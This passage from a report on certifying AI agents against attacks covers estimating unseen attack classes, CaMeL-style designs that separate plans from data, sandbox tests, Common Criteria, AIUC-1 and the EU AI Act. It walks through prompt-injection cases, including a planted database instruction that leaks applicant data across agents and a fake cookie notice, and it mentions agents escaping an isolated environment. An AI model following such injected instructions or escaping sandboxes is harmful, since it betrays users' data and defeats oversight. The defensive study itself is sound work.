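People repeat attacks that work, as they did in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, so even one red team's finds are not random. Repeats make the estimate too low because they increase $n$ without adding rare classes. If 100 of the 200 finds in the invented run were one person's repeats of a single trick, counting that trick once would leave 101 finds and double the estimate to about 3%.

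A high estimate is therefore more useful than a low one. If a third of the attacks a team finds belong to classes it has seen only once, the team should keep looking. A share near zero could mean either that the team has found nearly everything or that it has run out of ideas for new attacks.

### The estimate depends on who sorts the finds

Böhme mentions a study in which expert taxonomists correctly judged whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee only 60% of the time. The boundaries between classes of attack are even less clear. Both formulas depend on the smallest classes, so a single decision about whether two attacks belong to the same class can change the estimate a great deal.

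The table shows the same 200 discovered attacks sorted in three ways. The second analyst thinks one large class of 40 attacks is really ten narrower classes. Six of these contain one attack each, one contains two, and three contain the remaining 32. The third analyst keeps the original classes but merges the three rarest into a class called "other".

| Sorting | Classes found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next find is new | Chao1 minimum |
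|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1.5% | 14 |
| One large class split into ten | 21 | 9 | 3 | 4.5% | 34 |
| Three rare classes merged | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 10 |

The third analyst could report that the list appears complete, even though the team has found nothing new and fixed nothing. A vendor that sorts its own findings has a reason to prefer the third analyst's sorting. Setting the sorting rules before testing would prevent deliberate merging of classes, but it wouldn't show which level of detail is right. An estimate of unseen classes means little unless the assessor also reports the rules and counts behind it.

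### New tools and new classes

Rare finds are evidence about other rare things that the same search could have caught. Böhme notes that a net may not hold species smaller than its mesh, and argues in the later essay on vulnerability-guided hardening that some fish will slip through every net. A sample of attacks on an email assistant with no browser contains no attacks from web pages, so it has no singletons that could be evidence of them. A red team that tested agents before they could install third-party plugins would have found no malicious plugins, however many attacks it tried.

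Singh (2026) argues in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that results from a finite assessment do not necessarily hold during later operation.

When a company gives an agent a browser or replaces its model, the old counts describe a different system, so the red team has to start a new sample. Estimates are least reliable when the sample is new. In Böhme's experiments, the estimated total after one minute of fuzzing ranged from about a tenth of the later figure to about seven times that figure, depending on the program.

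## Proofs and system designs that cover every attack within a model

Statistical estimates extrapolate from attacks that somebody has tried, but a proof can also cover untried ones. The prover states a property, such as "no outsider learns the contents of a confidential message", and shows that no attacker within the threat model can violate it. An assessor with such a proof doesn't need a list of attack classes, but the model in the proof must match the real system.

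### "For every attacker" in place of a list

Cryptographers define security with games between an attacker and a referee. A game for the hypothetical email assistant could go like this:

1. The referee flips a coin and puts one of two confidential messages in the inbox. The attacker knows both messages but not which one is there.
2. The attacker sends the assistant up to ten emails with any content at all.
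3. The user asks for a summary of the inbox, which only the user sees.
4. The attacker reads everything the assistant has sent to outsiders and guesses which message is in the inbox.

An attacker who learns nothing will guess correctly half the time. The assistant is secure in this game if, for every attacker $A$,

$$\Pr[A \text{ guesses correctly}] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is very small. The definition limits how many emails the attacker sends and what the attacker sees, but it doesn't restrict the wording. Hidden text, codes, foreign languages and tricks that someone invents next year are all just ways of writing ten emails.

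An assistant that never sends anything would win this game, so a second requirement has to say that the agent does its job when nobody attacks it. A more general game covers both. Let $\varphi(\text{request}, \text{context}, \text{result})$ be true if the result is acceptable, given what the user asked for and what the agent read. The attacker chooses the context and wins if $\varphi$ is false. If the agent produces acceptable results with probability $p$ when there is no attacker, the attacker's advantage is

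$$\Pr[\text{attacker wins}] - (1-p).$$

An agent that fails at 10% of ordinary tasks and 12% of attacked ones gives the attacker an advantage of two percentage points.

Nobody can write a program that computes $\varphi$ for every request and every inbox, so designers have to replace it with a narrower rule that software can check, such as "send nothing to an address the user did not supply". A proof covers only that rule.

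Cryptographers usually prove that a system is secure by showing how to turn any successful attacker into a program that solves a mathematical problem they believe is hard. Such beliefs can be wrong. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes how an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, with a machine-checked proof. Agent designers have no comparable hard problem to rely on, so they try to prevent the attacker's text from affecting certain actions at all.

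### seL4 and the timing its model left out

Operating-system researchers have proved security properties of this kind for real software. In 2013, a team gave the first proof of information-flow security for a high-performance, industrial-strength operating-system kernel, seL4. The proof showed that the kernel kept data confidential and intact under a stated policy about who may access what. Böhme puts the kernel at about 8,700 lines of code and the proof at 200,000 lines, or roughly 23 lines of proof per line of code.

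Spectre violated that confidentiality a few years later through differences in execution time. The proof remained valid because its model of the kernel did not include timing. It still ruled out every leak that the model could represent, so an attacker had to find one outside the model.

Adding timing to the model is hard because the prover has to list the timing channels, which are the ways a secret can make hardware run faster or slower. A prover could deal with Spectre by requiring that the processor never run ahead on a branch that depends on a secret, and with Meltdown by requiring that secrets never affect which data is in the processor's cache. But Böhme points out that these are only some of the possible timing channels, and future processors may add others.

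The property being proved can also be incomplete. Researchers proved that the consensus protocol behind Bitcoin was safe and would keep making progress, but dishonest participants could still vote more than once, and an attacker could still split the network. To protect against these attacks, designers had to add two more properties, accountable safety and finality.

### Memory safety and certified robustness

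A guarantee can be useful even if it covers only one kind of flaw. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents buffer overflows and over-reads in ordinary code by checking that each position is within the block of memory being accessed, and it rejects programs that might use memory after releasing it. Programmers don't need to know about a particular overflow attack to be protected from it. They still have to trust the compiler and any code where they have turned the checks off.

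*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) recommends memory-safe languages for the software around an agent's model, but warns that they do not prevent prompt injection or bad decisions about permissions. A program with no memory errors can still follow a stranger's instructions. The term "memory-safe" is narrow enough to make the guarantee easy to interpret, and few buyers would take it to mean "secure".

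"Certified robustness" is easier to misread. It comes mainly from research on image classifiers, which attackers can fool by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. A certificate guarantees that no change smaller than a certain size will alter the classifier's answer. One method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image and counts the answers. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the most common answer has a share of at least $a$, and every other answer has a share of at most $b$, then the answer cannot change within a distance of

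$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(a) - \Phi^{-1}(b)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability to a position on the normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the distance is about 0.64. This covers every attack within that distance, including those that nobody has thought of, except for a small chance that the sampled shares were misleading.

However, the certificate doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an image can receive a certificate after an attacker has altered it, and the certificate then guarantees that the wrong answer is stable. A classifier that gives every image the same label would earn a certificate for every image. The usual certificates also don't cover rotating the image, and an attacker who can see them learns which changes won't work. Cullen and colleagues conclude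 that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and may reduce security if people drop other precautions.

A limit on distance would fit agents even less well, because an attacker who emails an assistant has no original text to stay close to and can choose every word.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design for agents that limits what injected text can do, whatever the text says. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) works through the example of a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes, which an attacker may have altered.

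1. A privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that opens the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the notes without showing them to the privileged model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns a document name and an email address.
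4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their labels, so it treats the address as untrusted because the notes are.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies rules to the labels. One rule might allow the email only if the user already trusts the address, and otherwise ask the user to approve it.

Suppose the attacker writes in the notes that the assistant should delete the user's files. This may corrupt the quarantined model's output, but that output can only be a wrong name or address, and the program has no step that deletes anything. The design Willison proposed in 2023 had the two models but not the labels and rules, so an attacker could still replace Bob's address with another one, and the program would send the document there.

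*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main property control-flow integrity, meaning the agent's tool calls stay within a plan made only from trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but can't add a new one. The argument for this doesn't depend on how the text is worded, so it applies to all four classes in the hypothetical company's taxonomy and to any class the company missed.

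### What CaMeL costs

In tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL consistently stops nearly all attacks, but results vary widely on how much work the agent can still do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the developers' main result, and *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) gives their result for an older model, GPT-4o. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun with adapted software on all the benchmark's tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran the banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus*.

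| Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' main result, o3 model | None within the threat model | 77% | 84% with no defense |
| Developers' result, GPT-4o | 0% | 54% | 83% with no defense |
| Adapted rerun, all tasks | 0 of 629 | 30% | 61% with SecureClaw, a rival design |
| Banking rerun, GPT-5.2 | 0 of 231 completed runs | 38% | 67% with CaMeL's rules switched off |

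Some of the variation comes from the models and from adapting the software. But the rules themselves also have a large effect, since switching them on in the banking rerun nearly halved the number of completed tasks. Some tasks require the agent to act on what it reads, which strict rules forbid. The developers also acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain the rules, and that users may tire of approving actions. CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

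The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than the argument behind them. Narisetty and colleagues warn that nobody has yet subjected designs of this kind to the independent adaptive testing that broke so many earlier defenses. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 attacks in the banking suite need a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve. Keeping the plan separate is generally enough to stop those 97, so a high score is weak evidence that the rules work, since they matter mainly for the other 47.

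### Attacks outside CaMeL's model

CaMeL controls actions and is explicitly not designed to prevent attacks that only change text, so a stranger's email could still make the assistant give the user a false summary. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so an attacker who gets the user to paste in a malicious paragraph can influence the plan directly.

Defense is harder when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but an attacker has replaced the file. The agent makes the tool call the user asked for, and only the payment details are wrong. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. A rule against using untrusted payment details would block the attack, but it would also block the task when the file is genuine.

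Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar weakness. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the privileged model write a plan with branches for everything it expects to appear on the screen. The adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. But a plan might include a branch for closing cookie notices, and an attacker can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The agent clicks it and arrives at the attacker's website while still following its plan. Rules about data don't help much, because a click at a given position on the screen could mean almost anything.

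The labels can also fail to track a secret. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks themselves, and Garby and colleagues found others by studying the interpreter. One is a version of a puzzle that has been known since the 1970s. Suppose a program handles a secret bank balance as follows:

1. It sets two public values, A and B, to true.
2. If the balance is above a threshold, it sets A to false.
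3. If A is true, it sets B to false.
4. If B is true, it sends an email to an outsider.

When the balance is high, A becomes false and the program skips the instruction in step 3. CaMeL labels a value as secret only when an instruction that depends on a secret changes that value, so B keeps its public label. The email goes out and reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't write this program, because the plan comes from the user's request, but the example shows that the labels aren't reliable for every plan the privileged model could write.

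### Proofs about the interpreter and the plan

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommended a machine-checked proof that secret data cannot influence public outputs except through authorized channels. Garby and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for LLMbda, a small programming language they designed for agents. They showed that changing the secret inputs does not change the probabilities of the public outputs, apart from what an observer can learn from whether the program finishes. The theorem applies to every program in the language, including those a language model writes while the agent is running. They checked the proof in Lean, and the interpreter in the proof also runs the agent, which removes one common gap between a formal model and the real system.

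Their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice the share that CaMeL completed with its rules on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both were on the task in which the attacker replaces the payment file. The agent can do this task only if the plan declares the file's contents trustworthy, which the theorem allows. The proof also assumes that the developer has labeled every source correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool.

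*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. It turns the plan into a diagram of everything that could happen, including both sides of every branch, and searches the diagram for violations of a rule, such as never disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If the search finds a violation, the privileged model gets a description of it and tries to repair the plan. The diagram allows loops to repeat any number of times, so the search should not miss a violation because a loop ran longer than expected, but it may reject some safe plans. The search can only find violations of rules that someone has written.

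### Secure agents that are insecure together

Companies increasingly build systems in which one agent gives work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that such a system can be vulnerable even if CaMeL protects every agent in it. In their test, a user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service.

1. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for the applicants' details. The attacker had planted an instruction in the database to send the details to an outside address as well.
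2. The database agent returned the text, including the instruction. Both agents treated it as untrusted data, and neither changed its plan.
3. The coordinating agent put a summary of the text into its request to a notification agent.
4. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its privileged model read the attacker's instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

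Each agent followed a plan based on what it had been told to trust, but untrusted text became trusted when it passed from one agent to the next. The researchers' new design sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the labels on the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0.0% with the new design. A tester who saw only the 0.2% could easily have mistaken it for a few unlucky runs and missed that the guarantee did not hold.

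### Access control and sandboxes

A less drastic approach lets the agent's model read anything but checks each action it proposes. If the checker always applies a rule correctly, every action it allows satisfies the rule, however badly an attacker has misled the model. This is easy to prove, but it depends on the checker being correct, and an attacker may be able to mislead a checker that is also a language model.

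Progent, a system that restricts which tools an agent may call and with what arguments, falls in between. Ordinary software enforces the rules, but a language model writes them and may loosen them after seeing a tool's output. Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tried to exploit this by disguising malicious actions as steps the user had already authorized. Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the disguised attacks did no better, at 2.6%. However, the researchers used only one handwritten attack and a small model, and the disguise may have made the injected instructions less persuasive to the agent itself. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

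Operating systems have long restricted untrusted users and programs. Pirch and colleagues apply the same approach to agents by assuming that an attacker can make the model produce any output, then asking what the surrounding software would still prevent. In May 2026 they tested four popular open-source agents with 16 attacks, counting an attack as successful if it worked in any of three tries. OpenClaw failed all 16, NemoClaw failed 11, and IronClaw and Nanobot failed seven each, although four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw. Writing IronClaw's core in Rust did not prevent one user from extracting another user's data.

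Five of the attacks tested sandboxing, which restricts a program to explicitly allowed files and other resources. They included overwriting the agent's own code and stealing stored passwords. Nanobot blocked all five, while small mistakes let one through in IronClaw and another in NemoClaw. OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default and failed all five. Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default. The researchers had switched it on, so a buyer who kept the default settings would not get the same protection.

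Blocking five attacks is, by itself, only weak evidence that a sandbox would block a sixth. Whether the sandbox covers every way out matters more, as it did with the isolated environment that OpenAI's agents escaped. An assessor can look for gaps, such as a helper program that runs outside the sandbox, without guessing what the attacker will write.

### Checking assumptions instead of counting classes

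If the hypothetical company rebuilt its email assistant on CaMeL, an assessor would no longer need to ask whether its four classes of injection were complete. The assessor would instead need to know whether these assumptions hold:

- The user's request contains no text from an attacker.
- Everything from outside carries an untrusted label, including senders' names and stored memories.
- Every tool call goes through the interpreter.
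- The rules forbid everything that the company wants to prevent.
- Outsiders can observe only the messages that the assistant sends.

For a fixed system, engineers can check the labels and the tool calls by listing every input and every tool. They can't check this way whether the rules are sufficient, because the company may not have thought of every harm. The assumption about what outsiders can observe is also open-ended, since an outsider might learn something from the assistant's response time or failures. seL4's proof depended on an assumption of that kind, and rechecking the proof's 200,000 lines would not have revealed the problem.

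## What existing security certificates claim about attacks

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), the international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, requires vendors to write down the assumptions behind a security guarantee so that buyers can check them. But the assumptions are in long documents that few buyers open, and the certificate itself is easy to mistake for a promise that the product is secure. Certificates for AI agents have the same problem.

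### What a Common Criteria evaluation measures

The vendor writes a security target, which identifies the exact product, its security functions, the threats it should counter and the environment it is meant to run in. The vendor can base the security target on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product. An independent laboratory then checks the product against the security target, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work.

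A product that passes a Common Criteria evaluation receives an Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which measures how thoroughly the laboratory checked it. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003), EAL1 means the security functions work correctly, EAL4 adds a review of the design and an independent search for vulnerabilities, and EAL7 requires formal verification.

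A higher evaluation assurance level (EAL) doesn't make the requirements stricter. Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* describes a hypothetical customer who needs software that always paints the screen black. A vendor could get EAL4 certification for software that very reliably paints the screen red, and the certificate would be correct even though the software would be useless to that customer.

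Common Criteria also grades the search for vulnerabilities by attack potential, a score for how difficult an attack is. The score depends on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment the attacker needs. Under the rules in force in 2002, an EAL4 product had to resist only attackers with low attack potential. A list of attack classes doesn't show difficulty, because a single class such as prompt injection includes both sentences that anyone could write and sentences that take hundreds of attempts to find.

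### The Windows 2000 certificate

Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002, after an evaluation that took more than two years. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) states that the system met every requirement in its 121-page security target. It also states that it is not a government endorsement and carries no warranty.

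The result applied under these conditions:

- The computer runs Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one further fix, on hardware that the security target lists.
- It operates in "a relatively benign environment", where all the information is equally sensitive and every user has clearance for that level.
- The administrators are competent and honest.
- One organization manages the whole network and protects its communications.
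- Only authorized people can physically reach the machines.

Redmond Channel Partner reports that the laboratory did not evaluate e-mail services, web-based applications or the firewall. Shapiro quotes the protection profile as covering only "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security" by people assumed not to be hostile. The reviewers, however, expected that some users might try to bypass the controls.

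The evaluators installed Windows in five configurations, ran the whole automated test suite on each, and wrote extra tests for areas they thought Microsoft had covered badly. They concluded that the combined tests addressed all of the product's security functions. Shapiro also wrote that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all, which is at least misleading about this evaluation.

That conclusion is a coverage claim about the product's functions rather than about classes of attack. Engineers can list the functions of a fixed product, so the claim may well be true. But a function could pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried.

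### What happened nine months later

On 16 July 2003, Microsoft (2003) announced a critical flaw in the part of Windows 2000 and other Windows versions that handles requests from programs on other machines. The flaw was a buffer overrun, which let an attacker take complete control of a computer by sending it an overlong input over the network. At least three groups published working attack code within a week, and the Blaster worm used the flaw to spread in August (Redmond Channel Partner, *Blaster Worm Exploits RPC DCOM Vulnerability*, 2003). Microsoft had disclosed another buffer overrun affecting Windows 2000 a week before the July announcement, and a later Microsoft bulletin covered two more.

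The certificate never ruled out flaws like the one Blaster exploited. It recorded that a laboratory had followed the EAL4 procedure, and a laboratory can follow that procedure correctly and still miss a buffer overrun. This is a better defense of the certificate than the argument that Blaster came from the open internet, which the assumed environment excluded. An ordinary user on a well-managed internal network could have exploited the same flaw, and the reviewers had allowed for users who try to get around the controls.

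The attack also became much easier without any change to Windows. Finding the flaw probably took an expert, but a week later an attacker could download the code. A grade for attack potential can therefore go out of date quickly.

Customers who installed the July patch were no longer running the exact configuration the laboratory had tested, while those who did not install it were vulnerable to the worm. The evaluation partly addressed this problem by including Microsoft's process for tracking and fixing flaws. Redmond Channel Partner's columnist took this to mean that Windows would not need a new evaluation after every fix. When a product will certainly need fixes, certifying the process for making them may be more useful than certifying a single version.

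### What people thought the certificate meant

Microsoft's own statements varied. In an interview (Microsoft, 2002), Microsoft executive Mike Nash said that certification does not mean a product has no vulnerabilities, but that it gives "a higher level of assurance that the product is secure". The interview's introduction called the award the "highest level" of certification for the broadest set of real-world scenarios, though there are three levels above EAL4. In Microsoft's press release, the Gartner analyst John Pescatore recommended making certification at such levels a top criterion for all software purchases.

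Critics objected more to how people interpreted the evaluation than to the evaluation itself. Redmond Channel Partner's columnist argued that the evaluation had shown Windows 2000 to be "securable", meaning that a careful administrator could configure it to meet the requirements. In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) agreed with Shapiro's general idea but complained that people often overstate what an assurance level shows about security. Microsoft later obtained EAL4 certificates for other products under the same profile. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) noted that the profile's many requirements for audit records, user authorization and documentation were probably not what people first imagine a secure product needs.

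A buyer who read the documents would have seen their limits and would not have expected protection from Blaster. But few buyers read a 121-page security target, and everyone else heard only that Windows 2000 was certified.

### Which attacks AIUC-1 requires tests for

The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, in 2025. Certified organizations include the accounting firm KPMG and the makers of the coding tools Cursor and Lovable. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the professional body for US accountants joined AIUC in October 2026 in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents.

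LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* summarizes the January 2026 version as 49 requirements. Most of them call for a policy, a safeguard or a record. Six call for tests by outsiders:

| Requirement | What the testers look for | Interval in LatticeFlow's summary |
|---|---|---|
| B001 | Failures caused by adversarial inputs and prompt injection | Not stated |
| C010 | Harmful outputs, such as biased or deceptive answers | At least every three months |
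| C011 | Outputs outside the agent's intended scope | At least every three months |
| C012 | Other outputs that the organization has defined as high-risk | At least every three months |
| D002 | False or invented statements | At least every three months |
| D004 | Unauthorized tool calls and access to restricted information | At least every three months |

According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary page from a certified vendor, a certificate generally lasts 12 months and stays valid only with technical tests at least every three months. This is frequent for software certification, though MITRE now updates its list of attacks on AI every month.

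Only B001 is mainly about attackers, and it names only one attack class that this report would recognize, prompt injection. For the rest, it requires the testing program to follow a recognized taxonomy of threats. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes the requirement similarly. Most of AIUC-1's list of attacks therefore comes from outside the standard, so the tests can cover new techniques without a revision of the standard. But the available taxonomies divide attacks very differently, so a buyer needs to know which taxonomy and version the testers used.

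The organization seeking certification also has to write part of the list, its own taxonomy of high-risk outputs, and C012 tests the agent against those definitions. This makes sense because a bank and a hospital worry about different outputs, but the agent won't be tested for a harm the organization overlooks.

AIUC maintains the standard with advice from a consortium of more than 250 corporate security leaders. Some advisers are also customers. UiPath, for example, which sells software for automating office work, is both a certified vendor and a founding technical contributor. Such companies know a lot about how agents fail, but they also have an interest in requirements they can meet.

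OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), published in May, compares AIUC-1 with OWASP's top ten for agents. It identifies eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements, including agents' identities, containment while they run, and the origin of their components. A month later, Microsoft added supply chain compromise and false claims of identity between agents to its taxonomy. An agent could have met every AIUC-1 requirement that spring without anyone having examined either problem closely.

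### What an AIUC-1 certificate states

Schellman, the first firm authorized to do AIUC-1 audits, describes the steps in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards, helps the vendor close them, and runs the technical tests. Schellman then reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent and its maker conform to the standard. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

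UiPath (2026) described its certificate more generously, as validating that its agents "operate safely and securely in real-world business environments". Its head of security added that the agents were built to "resist sophisticated attacks". As with Windows 2000, a finding of conformance was presented in the press as a statement about security.

UiPath's announcement mentions more than 2,000 test scenarios but gives no results for them. In the best case, all 2,000 were independent attacks on one agent and every attack failed. The rule of three would then put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.15% per attempt, so an attacker with 50 independent attempts would have up to a 7% chance of succeeding at least once. The actual evidence about attacks must be weaker, because the scenarios were spread over several products and the standard also covers problems that aren't attacks, such as invented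 answers.

The measured success rate of an attack also depends on how many attempts testers allow. Vaughan (2026), in *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative*, cites tests in which allowing 25 attempts raised the success rate from 57% to 80%. A certificate that doesn't state how many times testers tried each attack could be based on a rate from few attempts or from many.

Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, raises three further problems:

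- AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit will cover.
- The vendor chooses and pays the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.
- AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified vendors.

Zeltser compares the last arrangement to the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on a bad certificate, because they insure the agents. That gives them a real incentive to certify carefully, though a weaker one if AIUC can pass most of the loss on to other insurers.

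Zeltser still treats an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents. He advises buyers to find out which agent and model versions the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### "100%" of a category

Vendors and toolmakers also publish their own mappings to these lists without an assessor. For example, *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?* by msaleme advertises a free tool with 209 security tests and claims it covers 100% of AIUC-1's security requirements.

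Under that figure, the page lists four requirements: adversarial robustness, detection of adversarial input, input filtering and limits on what outputs reveal. LatticeFlow's summary lists nine in the same area. The five missing from the page include restrictions on the agent's actions and on users' access. The omission may be innocent, since the page also refers to "15/20" requirements in total, and the toolmaker may have counted only those that software can test. But a reader who sees "100%" next to "Security" would not guess that some requirements were left out.

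Even with all nine, the figure would show only that the tool has something to offer for each requirement. The same applies to a vendor who announces that a product covers ten out of ten items on an OWASP list. "Covers prompt injection" could mean any of the following:

1. The product has a feature that is relevant to prompt injection, such as a filter.
2. Someone has tested that feature with some injections.
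3. The feature stopped those injections.
4. The feature stops injections by an attacker who adapts to it.

A mapping usually establishes only that a defense is present. The filter PIGuard would get a tick for input filtering, even though it did not reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks in tests by He and colleagues.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It names five kinds of attack that providers must address where appropriate: poisoning of training data, poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err (which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion), attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws.

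Prompt injection is not on the list, but some injections fit it. The job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV has designed an input to make the model err, and the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. An email that makes an assistant forward private messages is a less clear fit. The assistant has arguably made a mistake, but specialists mostly use "evasion" for inputs that fool a classifier. HITRUST, a US organization that certifies information security, gives evasion and prompt injection as separate examples of threats in its requirements for AI systems.

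The general duty probably covers a stranger who plants instructions in an email, because the stranger is clearly trying to change what the assistant does. The list matters more for testing, because a provider who used it as a test plan could spend months on poisoned data and altered images without ever testing a malicious email. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions more generally.

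*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act gave providers 16 more months to prepare by moving the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk duties start in August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

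Article 15 sets no tests or maximum success rate for attacks. It leaves those details to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting. A provider who follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of recruitment systems and most other standalone high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so a declaration that a system meets Article 15 will often not be a certification in the sense used here.

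### Requirements without a fixed list

HITRUST avoids some of the trouble with lists by requiring organizations to keep looking for threats. An organization must identify the threats to its AI system before deploying a new model, at least twice a year afterwards, and after any security incident involving the system. It must also record each threat and the component it affects. HITRUST separately requires security assessments, such as red teaming, before a new model or significantly changed infrastructure goes into use and at least once a year.

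Tying a review to new models and incidents is sensible, since a yearly test alone would leave an agent with a new plugin untested for months. The weakness is that the organization identifies its own threats, so an assessor can confirm that it keeps a threat register but may struggle to tell whether the register is any good.

NIST is developing something closer to a list of defenses. Its control overlays project adapts its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for systems of several agents. Vaughan expects publication between late 2026 and 2027. One existing control, least privilege, requires that a program have only the access its task needs. For a coding agent, this would mean limiting which files, network connections and tools it can use. As with a sandbox, an assessor can check these limits without knowing every attack. The overlays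 are guidance, and meeting them would not by itself give a product a certificate.

### The case for certifying agents anyway

Like CWE, these schemes can help buyers compare products without a complete list of attacks. If two email assistants have been through the same tests under the same conditions, a company choosing between them can spend its own time on whatever the tests left out. That was also the purpose of Common Criteria, and Redmond Channel Partner's columnist defended it for that reason but warned readers not to treat it as a guarantee.

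Certification also sets a minimum standard. An organization that has to log its agent's actions, restrict the agent's tools and plan for a breach will probably handle an unforeseen attack better than one that does none of this. Several of AIUC-1's requirements are of this kind, and they may help more against new attacks than the tests for known ones.

Contracts and insurance do not require proof of security. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that customers of a certified agent are insured through Lloyd's of London against the failures that AIUC-1 is meant to prevent. Stan considers this more concrete than a voluntary code of conduct because someone loses money if the controls fail. The insurance also settles who pays without waiting for courts to decide fault.

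An insurer can work with an incomplete list of attacks because it only has to estimate average losses. Suppose it covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance per year of an attack that costs $1 million. It should expect about ten such attacks a year, costing $10 million in total, so a premium a little above $10,000 per agent would be enough in most years.

This works only if the losses are mostly independent. If all 1,000 agents share a weakness, and there is a 1% chance per year that someone exploits it in all of them, the expected annual loss is still $10 million. But the insurer would pay nothing in most years and owe $1 billion in a bad one, so years of low claims would be very weak evidence about the risk. Shared weaknesses are a realistic concern for agents, since one family of nearly identical injections worked on nine models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

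Comparing breaches at certified and uncertified vendors would test more directly whether certification works, but a simple comparison could mislead. Vendors who pay for an audit may already have been more careful, and they may attract larger customers who interest attackers more. Researchers would need to compare agents with similar tools, data and exposure, ideally before and after certification. Insurers' claims records could help, though they would include only breaches that somebody noticed and the policy covered.

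## How to word and test a coverage claim

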